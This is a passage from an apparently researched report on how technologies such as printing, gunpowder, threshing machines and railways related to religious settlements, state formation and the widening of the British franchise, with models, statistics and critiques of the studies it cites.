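Before Gutenberg had printed anything, the followers of Jan Hus, a Czech preacher whom the Church burned in 1415, defeated several crusades and in 1436 won recognition for their own form of communion in Bohemia. Their movement stayed largely within the Czech lands, however, while Luther's reached much of northern Europe within a generation. The contrast suggests that a reform movement could survive without print but could hardly spread as far and as quickly as Luther's did.

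### When the conflict was settled

Printers were at work throughout western Europe by 1480, so that year is a reasonable, if slightly late, date for the first wide use of printing. The first response came in Gutenberg's own city, Mainz, where in 1485 and 1486 the archbishop forbade anyone to print German translations without approval and appointed censors to examine them. His order had little effect elsewhere, and printing remained lightly regulated until the Reformation alarmed the authorities.

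The end of the religious conflict can be dated to the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 or to the end of the Thirty Years' War. The Peace of Augsburg allowed each prince in the Empire to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, with special rules for some cities. Dittmar and Seabold treat it as the legal settlement. It held for more than sixty years and fixed much of Germany's religious map for centuries. But it left out the growing number of Calvinists, the followers of the French reformer John Calvin, and the main contenders kept trying to change the result. The Habsburgs returned many Austrian cities to Catholicism, and in 1618 a revolt in Bohemia began the Thirty Years' War.

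The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, gave Calvinists legal recognition. It also tied most rights of worship and Church property to the situation in 1624, so a prince who converted could no longer require his subjects to convert too. These arrangements broadly lasted until the Empire dissolved in 1806. 1648 is the better date for the settlement because a settlement requires the contenders to stop trying to overturn it.

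Conflicts over the press itself lasted longer. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of early laws, records that the Empire's free cities issued at least 24 printers' ordinances after one at Basel in the sixteenth century. Many combined censorship with rules against reprinting another printer's books. The English Crown made a similar bargain in 1557, when it gave the Stationers' Company control of printing and expected the company to help suppress forbidden books. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, and English governments never restored general licensing before publication. The Statute of Anne gave authors a limited copyright in 1710, but booksellers kept claiming a permanent one until the House of Lords rejected it in *Donaldson v Beckett* in 1774.

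| Conflict | End point | Years from 1480 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion in the Empire | Peace of Augsburg, 1555 | 75 |
| Religion in the Empire | Peace of Westphalia, 1648 | 168 |
| Press licensing in England | End of licensing, 1695 | 215 |
| Copyright in England | Statute of Anne, 1710 | 230 |
| Copyright in England | *Donaldson v Beckett*, 1774 | 294 |

The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. The Peace of Augsburg came 38 years after Luther's theses, and the Peace of Westphalia came 131 years after them. The longer count of 168 years includes 37 years when printers were busy across Europe but there was not yet a Protestant movement to reach a settlement with.

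## Gunpowder warfare and the growth of European states

Around 1500 most European rulers taxed lightly, had no professional bureaucracy and hired soldiers when they needed them. By 1780 France, Austria, Prussia and Russia each kept more than 150,000 men under arms and relied on regular taxes to pay for them. Historians have often attributed much of this change to gunpowder, because it made war so expensive that only rulers with large revenues could keep fighting. The evidence for gunpowder's political effects is far better than the evidence for the stirrup's, but the change took about three centuries, which is long for a turning point.

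### The military revolution

Michael Roberts, a historian of Sweden, brought the idea of a "military revolution" to prominence in a lecture at Belfast in 1955. As Black explains in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, Roberts concentrated on the years 1560 to 1660, when Dutch and Swedish commanders introduced new tactics and drill. Soldiers with firearms needed constant practice, so governments began to train them year-round instead of dismissing them after each campaign.

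In 1976 Geoffrey Parker doubted that the new tactics had been as decisive as Roberts claimed. Parrott (1985), in *Strategy and Tactics in the Thirty Years' War*, credits him with the first general criticism of Roberts. The battle of Nördlingen in 1634 counted against Roberts's view, because Spanish troops who still fought in the older style helped to crush a Swedish army. Parker gave much more weight to siege cannon and the fortresses built to resist them, and his version has shaped most later work.

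Medieval town walls were tall and thin, and most sieges failed. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) describes how cannon ended the protection these walls gave over roughly 75 years. Charles VII of France used cannon to retake English-held towns in the 1430s and 1440s, and Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453.

By about 1525 Italian engineers had an answer to cannon, the *trace italienne*. Its walls were low and thick, with earth behind them to absorb the shot, and its angled bastions left attackers no blind spot to shelter in. An army now had to surround such a town and starve it, which took many men and a long time. The soldier and statesman Roger Boyle complained in the 1670s of "20 sieges for one battell". The walls were also very expensive. Siena finished a set in the 1550s before a Florentine army arrived, but had too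 little money left to hire enough mercenaries to defend them, and soon surrendered.

*State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) documents the growth in militaries and taxes that followed. France's army and navy together grew from 57,000 men in 1550 to 268,000 in 1780, and Austria's army grew from 9,000 to 253,000. Governments regularly spent 80 percent or more of their budgets on war. Between 1500 and 1780, the combined revenue of the major powers rose twentyfold. In England, the yearly tax per head rose from one and a half days of a town worker's wages to fifteen and a half.

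Parker thought weapons explained only part of this. The abstract of Parker (1976), *The "Military Revolution," 1560–1660*, attributes the growth of armies partly to factors "totally unrelated to the art of war itself". Population and trade were also growing, and a richer ruler can afford a bigger army regardless of its weapons.

### Tilly and the problem of earlier wars

The American sociologist Charles Tilly generalized this history into a theory, which he summarized as "War made the state, and the state made war". *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two processes in the theory. Inside a country, the need for money pushed the ruler to bypass local nobles and tax people directly. Abroad, the winners took land from the losers and used its resources to fight again. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

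War alone cannot explain the growth of European states, because earlier wars, including the Hundred Years War and the frequent wars between Italian cities, did not produce strong central governments. Gennaioli and Voth argue that war builds states only when victory depends on money.

### When money wins wars

In their model, two rulers decide how much revenue to raise before a possible war. If their armies are the same size, the chance that ruler H beats ruler F is:

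H^λ / (H^λ + F^λ)

Here H and F are the two rulers' revenues, and λ measures how strongly money affects who wins. The winner collects both revenues and the loser gets nothing. To raise more revenue, a ruler has to take tax collection away from local nobles and towns, by force or by buying them off, and this costs more in a divided country.

The threat of war therefore gives a ruler reasons both to raise more revenue and to raise less. Extra revenue improves his chance of winning, but he will spend it on the fighting and may lose it to the enemy afterwards. For two equally cohesive countries, Gennaioli and Voth find that each ruler raises 1 + (θ/4)(λ − 3) times what he would raise if peace were certain, where θ is the probability of war. The table assumes an even chance of war (θ = 1/2).

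| λ | Chance that a ruler with twice the revenue wins | Revenue raised, compared with certain peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 89% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 125% |

*Worked example from Gennaioli and Voth's formulas, for two equally cohesive countries.*

When money has little effect on who wins wars, the threat of war discourages state-building, because a rich ruler is a tempting target and not much safer than a poor one. This would explain why medieval wars left governments weak.

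For unequal countries, the model uses a linear version of the first formula, with λ on a different scale. In this version, a threat of war makes a ruler raise more revenue only if λ is greater than three quarters of his cost of centralizing. Suppose that cost is 1 in a cohesive country and 1.2 in a divided one, and the chance of war is again 50 percent. When λ is 0.4, both rulers raise less than in peacetime, by 22 percent in the cohesive country and 25 percent in the divided one. When λ is 0.8, the ruler of the cohesive country raises 4 percent more than in peacetime, while the ruler of the divided country raises 6 percent less. If the cohesive country is also much better at fighting, the divided country's revenue can keep falling as money becomes more important, so that its ruler in effect drops out of the competition.

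### The test on 374 battles

Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer power won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not help it. After 1650 the richer power usually won, and its chances rose with its revenue advantage. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap raised the richer side's chance of victory from about 55 to 63 percent. Differences in population had no consistent effect.

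The contrast between the two periods is less certain than it looks. The regression includes only 38 battles from before 1650, compared with 215 later ones. The estimated effect of money rises from 0.45 to 0.62, but the margins of error are so wide that the true effect may not have changed. The battles are better evidence that money helped to win wars after 1650 than that it did not help earlier.

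Gennaioli and Voth then scored countries for internal division, using each country's area, ethnic mix and number of separate states on its territory in 1300. Before 1650, taxes fell relative to wages in an eighth of the fifty-year periods for divided countries and in none for cohesive ones. After 1650, the shares were a third and an eighth. Poland is the extreme case. Its assembly of nobles could act only unanimously, and reform failed. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth in 1780, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

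This pattern fits the model well, although the main regressions on taxation use only 53 observations. The basic correlations agree with the theory, which is what Gennaioli and Voth set out to check. They do not claim to have identified a cause.

### Why cities merged instead of forming alliances

Allied cities could have shared the cost of expensive walls without forming a large state, but Mangini and Petroff argue that alliances failed because the best place for the new fortresses was along a common border. Interior cities would be safe behind them whether or not they paid, and a rich one might prefer to spend its money on its own walls. A border city would build only what it needed for itself. A central government could solve these problems by taxing everyone and building where the danger was.

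The Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading cities, won territory from Denmark in the fourteenth century but later gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to defend it. In the Dutch Republic, the city of Delft stopped neighbouring The Hague from building walls. When a Spanish army approached, Delft proposed burning The Hague down to keep the Spanish from using it.

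Mangini and Petroff tested the argument on a map of 6,378 fortified cities, mostly in central Europe. They found that walls built after 1450 stood closer to state borders than earlier walls had. They also divided the map into squares and measured how much border each one lost as states absorbed their neighbours. Squares that received artillery-proof walls lost more border than others, but only after 1600.

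That delay is a problem, because the new design was ready by about 1525. Mangini and Petroff suggest that most cities in the region first faced a serious threat in the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618. This is plausible, but strong states could also have led to the new fortifications. Louis XIV's engineer Vauban fortified France's eastern frontier as it advanced, so there a strong state came before many of the walls. The map also omits most of Italy, where the new fortresses originated.

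### The survival of small states

Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, rejects the link between war and large states. He mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790, defining a state as any territory that collected its own taxes, had its own executive and was not under foreign occupation. The typical state became much smaller over those centuries. Small states were also more likely to survive than large ones, even during the military revolution, whichever dates are used for it.

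Abramson argues that until the French Revolution money could buy soldiers as well as guns, and small trading states had plenty of money. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France. Trade created rich towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and these towns could pay for their independence. Large states formed where there were few such towns. This is consistent with Gennaioli and Voth's view that money won wars, but it undermines the assumption that only large states had money.

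Cederman and colleagues used Abramson's borders but came to nearly the opposite conclusion, largely because they instead measured the probability that two points chosen at random in Europe belonged to the same state.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median area of a state | 15,000 km² (1100) | 290 km² (1790) |
| Average area of a state | 33,000 km² (1400) | 71,000 km² (1790) |
| Number of states | 263 (1490) | 215 (1790) |
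| Chance that two random points share a state | 9% (1490) | 23% (1790) |

*Four measures of European state size, from Abramson and from Cederman and colleagues.*

The median size of states can stay the same while the largest state grows. Suppose a continent has one state with 40 units of land and sixty states with one unit each. If the large state conquers thirty of the small ones, the median state still has one unit, although a single government now rules 70 percent of the land. The chance that two points share a state is therefore a better measure of whether large states came to dominate Europe. Abramson's median describes the many tiny principalities of the Holy Roman Empire, each of which governed relatively few Europeans.

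Cederman and colleagues also matched border changes to 346 wars between states, counting a gain as war-related only if the two states had fought on opposite sides. Prussia grew mainly by war. France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting, and the Austrian Habsburgs expanded first through marriage and later by conquest from the Ottomans. Across all pairs of states, large states gained far more in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had already gained land by war tended to gain more. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, when dynastic unions could end a state without a battle. This explains much of Abramson's result on survival.

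Some scholars think that inheritance mattered more than conquest. Rulers increasingly left everything to the eldest son instead of dividing their lands, so family holdings grew. Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages were part of peace treaties. They admit that they cannot separate cause from effect, because war enlarges states and large states start wars. Their evidence is still the most direct, and it strongly supports the claim that war enlarged the major states. Its support for gunpowder as the reason is much weaker, because the link between war and expansion appears in every century from 1400 onwards. The estimated link does tend to grow stronger over time, as one would expect if war was becoming more expensive.

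### Gunpowder outside Europe

Historians have also used the military revolution to explain how Europeans came to rule much of the world. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, objects that its defining features were missing from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. A New York Journal of Books review of his *Empires of the Weak* cites Francisco Pizarro, who attacked the Inca empire with about 170 men and a few guns. European diseases and alliances with local peoples mattered more. In Asia, Europeans mostly deferred to the strong states they met. Gunpowder may still have been important within Europe. But as StrategyPage notes in its review of the book, the Ottomans, the Mughals of India and the Safavids of Persia all built large empires in the same period. European institutions were therefore not necessary for success in the age of gunpowder.

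China is the most useful comparison. Chinese armies used gunpowder weapons centuries before Europeans did, and had guns by the late thirteenth century. Yet under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), taxes were lower than under the previous dynasty, and local officials collected most of them. Gennaioli and Voth point out that the Ming had few powerful rivals. Their main enemies were steppe nomads, against whom early guns were much less effective. The historian Tonio Andrade adds that Chinese cities already had massive walls of packed earth, which early cannon could hardly damage. If so, the chain of events that Parker described could not begin in China, because the old fortifications still worked.

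A strong central state had also appeared in China long before gunpowder. After two and a half centuries of war, the kingdom of Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BC and ruled the whole country through appointed officials. Gennaioli and Voth list those centuries among the periods when frequent war did not lead to capable states, but that classification is hard to accept. Qin's rise suggests that intense competition between neighbours can centralize a government without gunpowder.

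### A critical juncture or slow selection

Historians disagree about when the military revolution happened. Abramson lists proposals that begin with the Hundred Years War in the fourteenth century and others that centre on the flintlock musket after 1660. A compromise period of 1450 to 1700 is far too long to be a critical juncture for Europe as a whole. If the juncture lasted 250 years and the outcome is the Europe of 1790, only 90 years later, Capoccia and Kelemen's formula gives a negative score however much the probability of that outcome rose.

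Slow selection, through the kind of competition Dafoe describes, fits the process better. Over several generations, rulers who financed war poorly lost territory or copied their rivals. Selection acted on more than weapons. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states also had an economic advantage, for example from common weights and measures, and that this went together with a greater capacity to wage war.

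Individual places did have critical junctures. Siena lost its independence within a few years of starting to build its walls. Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, suppressed the assembly that had represented local interests, and replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials. The province's taxes more than doubled. War was the trigger in both cases. The rising cost of war was a permissive condition, since it weakened towns and nobles that could once defend themselves. What replaced them depended on productive conditions such as the ruler's control over his own territory.

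No single settlement ended these conflicts across Europe, and territory continued to pass into fewer hands until the early twentieth century. In England, however, the narrower dispute over who should control permanent armies ended with the Bill of Rights of 1689, which forbade the Crown to keep one in peacetime without Parliament's consent. No later government has overturned that rule. It came 239 years after 1450, when siege cannon were in general use in western Europe, but only 44 years after Parliament created the New Model Army, England's first national standing army, in 1645.

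## Industrialization and the right to vote

The Bill of Rights strengthened Parliament, but even in 1830 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds, which industry had turned into large cities, had no members of Parliament of their own. Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had 232 inhabitants and two members. By the end of 1918 nearly all men and most women over thirty could vote. Britain industrialized over roughly the same period, and social scientists have long suspected a connection.

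Industry could widen the vote in several ways. Factories bring workers together in towns, where they can more easily form unions, hold meetings and strike. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argued that industry promoted democracy mainly by strengthening workers and weakening landlords. Industry also enriches some people who have no say in government and want one to protect their money. Growing cities need sewers and clean water, which a parliament of landowners may be slow to provide. Finally, workers who lose their jobs to machines may riot and frighten the ruling class into concessions.

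Who gained the vote can help show whether organized workers or new wealth drove a reform. Workers should have gained the vote from a reform they forced, whereas a reform driven by new wealth could have extended it only to manufacturers and shopkeepers.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Researchers have most closely traced the link between industrialization and the right to vote through lost work, starting on farms. Labourers threshed grain by hand, separating it from its husks, in the winter, when there was little other work. Threshing supplied up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

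Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across much of southern and eastern England over the following months. Rioters smashed threshing machines, burned barns and haystacks, and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". There were about 3,000 incidents before the army restored order.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added those listed in agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

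That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and British farmers preferred to grow it on lighter soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil.

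With this instrument, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The larger figure is too big to take literally, because at that rate the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused some 3,800 riots, more than the total recorded. The estimate is probably inflated because most machines were never advertised. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked machines, only 36 had advertised one. If each recorded machine represents several others, the effect of a single machine was much smaller.

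The instrument would also fail if wheat-growing parishes were more prone to riot for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to poor relief, population density or earlier unrest, although newspapers reported so little earlier unrest that this last check is weak. More persuasively, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers once kept animals. Both patterns are to be expected if people rioted because they had lost their livelihood. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also played a part, but the evidence that machines helped to cause the riots is good.

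### From riots to seats in Parliament

The rioters had no votes, and few of them were asking for any. If their riots helped bring about reform, they did so by changing the minds of people who already had power. Britain held a general election in the summer of 1830, before the riots peaked, and another in the spring of 1831. In between, a new Whig government under Earl Grey introduced a bill to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to men of moderate property. The Tories opposed it, so the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform.

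Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by reformers (the Whigs and a few Radicals) by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Across England, the reformers' share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, although their estimate of 5.2 points is closer to two fifths of it.

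Their other methods gave larger effects. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the difference was about 14 points. They also used an instrumental variable, the walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they date the first riots. The riots spread along the main roads, so places nearer Sevenoaks had more of them for reasons that probably had little to do with local politics. This method gave an effect of 2.53 points per riot. At that rate, the 9.4 riots near the average constituency would have had an effect of about 24 points, and without them the reformers would have lost ground.

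Distance from Sevenoaks is a risky instrument because it roughly matches distance from London. Aidt and Franck adjusted for each constituency's links to the capital, but when they added latitude and longitude, the instrument became too weak to rely on at the 10 km radius. The best evidence for the effect is that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots 50 to 75 km away also made no difference.

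The riots therefore probably helped the reformers, but they may not have decided the election. Aidt and Franck conclude that the reformers would not have won a majority without the riots. On their lowest estimate of the riots' effect, however, the reformers would still have won about 51 percent of English seats without them.

### The vote of 22 March 1831

The bill's closest vote came before that election, on 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons approved it in principle by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), examined how 466 English members voted. Violence in the countryside had no measurable influence on them. When violence in towns was considered alone, an extra 10,000 participants in a member's county raised the chance that he supported reform by 24 percentage points. But when the analysis also included petitions and peaceful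 agitation for reform, these had a significant effect and neither kind of violence did.

Members' self-interest also mattered. The bill created new seats in the counties and gave votes there to tenants whom landlords could influence. County members were 27 percentage points more likely than other members to support it.

The two studies are compatible because one concerns voters and the other members of Parliament. Voters in a market town could see the haystacks burning, whereas many members spent the winter in London. Even so, the 1831 vote weakens the case that threshing machines led to reform, because the bill won its closest vote with no visible boost from the rural riots. Peaceful protest was concentrated in London and the industrial towns of the Midlands and the North, where groups such as the Birmingham Political Union held mass meetings. This suggests that organized townspeople and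 new wealth contributed more to reform than labourers who had lost their work.

### Fear of revolution or the cost of policing

Grey told the House of Lords in November 1830 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and many historians have believed him. Aidt and Franck, in *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* (2013), found signs that the threat of revolution persuaded reluctant Whigs to support reform, but it seems to have hardened Tory resistance.

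*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) offers another reason why riots might have won votes for the Whigs. England had few professional police, so landowners served in unpaid cavalry units and paid private associations to prosecute criminals. The gentry had long opposed a paid police force because they thought the king would control it. The Whigs' reforms gave taxpayers' representatives control over public budgets, which made police forces acceptable. On this account, property owners who had suffered from riots supported reform so that the state could suppress future riots.

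The main evidence in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (2022) is that towns near the Swing riots spent about 35 percent more per head on their new police forces in 1837 and 1838 than other towns did, though the estimate is only weakly significant. The paper's online appendix also reports that members of Parliament from riot-stricken areas talked about disorder no more than other members did in the reform debates. Only about 6 percent of members' biographies describe them as wanting reform because they feared a revolution.

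If fear caused the swing to the Whigs, the swing should have faded after the bill passed. The appendix shows that riots also predicted Whig support in the 1832 and 1835 elections, but the link disappears after adjusting for the previous election's result, and Aidt and Franck found no link for 1835. These results do not settle whether fear caused the swing.

Because investors stood to lose their money in a revolution, their behavior gives some independent evidence. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that yields on British government bonds rose before the reform and fell after it, which they took as a sign of fear. In *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, Cox and Saiegh (2022) instead attribute these movements to speculation and ordinary political uncertainty, and find that investors did not treat threats to the bill as raising the risk of default.

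These criticisms weaken the claim that the elite expected a revolution, but they do not refute the link between riots and votes, which Cox and colleagues accept.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines led to riots | 9,674 parishes | Tested, size uncertain |
| Riots led to pro-reform seats in 1831 | 244 constituencies | Tested, size uncertain |
| Voters acted from fear of revolution | Speeches, biographies, police budgets, bond prices | Disputed |
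| Threshing machines led to pro-reform seats | The two tested steps combined | Inferred |
| The 1831 majority led to the 1832 Act | Historical narrative | Inferred |

*The chain from threshing machines to the Reform Act.*

Despite the majority of 1831, the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and Grey offered to resign the following May. After protests in the industrial towns, the king promised to create as many new lords as the bill needed, and the Tory peers gave way. The bill became law in June 1832. These two years were a critical juncture, since the reform could have failed at several points. Aidt and Franck think that Parliament would almost certainly have been reformed eventually, "but not in 1832". The threshing machine therefore helped, at most, to determine when reform happened.

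### Why an elite would share power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why rulers who face unrest may not be able to end it by offering money while keeping their power. The crowds know that once they go home, the rulers can stop paying. The right to vote is harder to take back, so granting it commits the rulers to share wealth in the future as well.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In any year there is a probability q that the poor are able to revolt. In such a crisis the elite can either make payments until the danger passes or give everyone the vote for good. Let D be a poor person's yearly income in a democracy, R the yearly income after a revolution, and T the largest yearly payment the elite can make. Let β be the weight people give to next year compared with this year. In this simplified notation, payments in crisis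 years fail to prevent a revolution if:

D − β(1 − q)T < R

The left side is what continued elite rule is worth to a poor person, as a yearly average. Rearranging gives the value of q below which the elite has to concede the vote:

q* = 1 − (D − R) / (βT)

Suppose a poor person earns 10 without any payments, 14 in a democracy and 12 after a revolution, so T is 4, and suppose β is 0.9. Then q* is about 0.44. If a crisis comes one year in twenty, elite rule is worth only 10.6 to the poor, who would do better to revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote. If a crisis comes four years in five, elite rule can be worth as much as 13.3, and payments are enough to prevent a revolution.

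The model thus implies that a working class that is always ready to revolt is less likely to get the vote, because it can force the elite to keep paying. It also implies that inequality makes the vote more likely, because the poor are harder to buy off with temporary payments in a more unequal society. Industry could therefore lead to democracy by widening the gap between rich and poor. Income inequality in England and Wales did rise steeply between 1823 and 1871, then fell.

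Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model fits the 1832 Reform Act poorly and the later reforms better. In the model, giving the vote to a minority does not work as a commitment, because the poor still cannot outvote the rich. But the 1832 Act raised the electorate only from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, and farm labourers gained nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to allow for gradual reform.

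Chartism, a mass movement for male suffrage, is harder for the theory to explain. The Chartists presented enormous petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, and Parliament rejected all three. They may not have posed a serious enough threat, but without an independent measure of the threat, the theory could explain Parliament accepting the petitions or rejecting them.

Foreign revolutions are one such measure, because they alarm rulers but don't result from conditions in the rulers' own countries. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that between 1820 and 1938 a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75 percent increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. A 4 percent chance of reform, for example, would rise to about 7 percent. They add that such shocks lead to reform only where economic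 conditions have already brought a country close to it. In the terms used for critical junctures, industrialization would be a permissive condition and the revolution a trigger.

### City services, new wealth and war

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* (2004), accept that the possibility of violence helped reform in Britain, but doubt that it was enough to persuade the elite. They argue that much of the elite could gain from a wider vote. Politicians can win over a small number of voters with jobs and favours, but this becomes too expensive as the number grows, and they do better to offer services that benefit everyone. As cities grew, such services became more valuable, so more of the elite had reason to prefer a large electorate.

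Evidence from local government only partly supports this. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found in 2010 that extending the local vote in English and Welsh towns was at first associated with lower spending on services such as sanitation. Middle-class taxpayers wanted to save money. Spending rose only after more of the poor could vote.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that rising economic groups drive democratization. In their account, manufacturers and merchants had more to fear from a state run by the old landed elite than from the poor, because that state could tax or seize their property, so they sought representation to protect it. This explains the reform of 1832 better than Acemoglu and Robinson's model does, because the industrial towns and the propertied middle class were the main winners. In the vote of March 1831, industrialists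 made up twice as large a share of the bill's supporters as of its opponents. But the theory explains less well why the poor were given the vote, since they might use it to tax manufacturers.

Mass war is a more plausible cause of the 1918 reform. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argued in 2008 that rulers offer political rights to citizens whose effort they need in war. Before the First World War, about 40 percent of British men could not vote. The government began to conscript men in 1916, and many soldiers then lost their place on the electoral register because they no longer lived at home. The 1918 Act gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. It also barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years, which strongly suggests that Parliament connected voting with service.

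War service explains the women's vote less well than the men's. Britain's 1918 Act excluded women under thirty, who had done much of the work in munitions factories. The Netherlands also extended the vote without fighting in the war, to all men in 1917 and to women in 1919. Still, the war gave British workers unusual bargaining power, because the government needed millions of them in the army and in the factories that supplied it. Such bargaining power depends on the need for human labour, which AI might reduce.

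### Britain's four steps

| Act | Main new voters | Change in the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class householders | About 0.4 million to 0.6–0.8 million (England only) |
| 1867 | Urban working men | 1.4 million to 2.5 million |
| 1884 | Farm labourers and miners | Roughly doubled |
| 1918 | Most remaining men, and most women over 30 | About 8 million to 21 million |

*Britain's main franchise reforms.*

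No single theory explains all four steps. Pearce notes in *The Great Reform Act of 1832* that historians now tend to stress how much of the old system survived the first step. Small boroughs and powerful patrons remained, and voters had no secret ballot until 1872.

Organized workers had more influence on the reform of 1867. The Reform League, founded in 1865, campaigned for male suffrage, and one of its meetings in London's Hyde Park turned into a riot in July 1866. A sharp economic downturn added to the pressure. Party competition also mattered. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli accepted a much wider vote than he had first proposed, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. In 1884 politicians organized much of the agitation. Unlike the Swing rioters, participants in these campaigns wanted political reform and had leaders who could negotiate for it. The campaigns fit the explanation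 that industrialization led to reform by crowding workers into towns and helping them organize. However, this report has no study of the later reforms, as detailed as those of 1831, that would separate the effect of workers' pressure from that of party advantage.

### Germany and France

The German constitution of 1871 gave the vote to men over 25, thirteen years before most British farm labourers got it. But the emperor chose the chancellor, whom the elected parliament, the Reichstag, could not remove. Prussia, the largest state, used a separate system for its own elections that gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Whether industry brought democracy to Germany therefore depends on whether democracy means the right to vote or control over the government.

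Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the threat of revolution was frequent in Germany. It had Europe's strongest socialist party, so the elite could credibly promise social insurance while keeping power. This explanation fits the decades after 1880 reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why men got the vote. The Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck had introduced male suffrage in northern Germany in 1867, when the socialists were still weak, partly because he expected rural voters to support the monarchy. Germany then became a leading industrial power without parliamentary government. The chancellor became answerable to the Reichstag only in October 1918, when Germany was losing the First World War.

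France widened the vote when it was still far less industrialized than Britain. Under the monarchy that took power in 1830, less than 1 percent of the population could vote. After the revolution of February 1848, the new republic gave the vote to all adult men, about nine million people. Roughly three quarters of the French still lived in the countryside, compared with about half of the British. In 1850 the assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis Napoleon restored it when he seized power the next year, but he managed elections closely. Lasting parliamentary government came only in the 1870s.

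France adopted male suffrage without advanced industry, while Germany had both and still lacked parliamentary control of the government. Industry may still have made electoral reform possible in Britain, where it moved people and wealth to places that were underrepresented in the old electoral system.

### How long the change took

Britain had well over a hundred water-powered cotton mills by about 1790, so that year is a reasonable date for the first wide use of factory machinery. The first response in electoral law was the Reform Act of 1832, 42 years later. The dispute over which men could vote was not settled until 1918, 128 years after factory machinery came into wide use. No government since then has tried to restore a property qualification for men. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, after a conflict that had much less to do with machines.

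Counting from about 1810, when farmers began to adopt the threshing machine more quickly, it took 22 years for the Reform Act of 1832 to pass. The Act did not give the vote to the labourers who had lost work to the machine. Most farm labourers could not vote until the reform of 1884, more than fifty years after the Swing Riots of 1830.

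## Railways, the telegraph and the reach of the state

Industry also gave governments new ways to reach the people they ruled. Railways and the electric telegraph spread across Europe and North America between the 1830s and the 1870s. Giuntini notes in *Relationships and Linkages between Railways and Telegraphy in Nineteenth-Century Europe* that Europeans built the two in parallel from the start. By the 1860s, a passenger could travel between Stockholm and Gothenburg, Sweden's two largest cities, in one day instead of several. During the same decades, many governments extended schools, taxes and public offices into places they had barely reached before, and Italy and Germany became single countries.

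State capacity is a government's ability to tax and monitor its population and carry out its decisions across its territory. Social scientists have long believed that it depended on fast transport, but until recently few had measured the effect.

### Supervising officials from a distance

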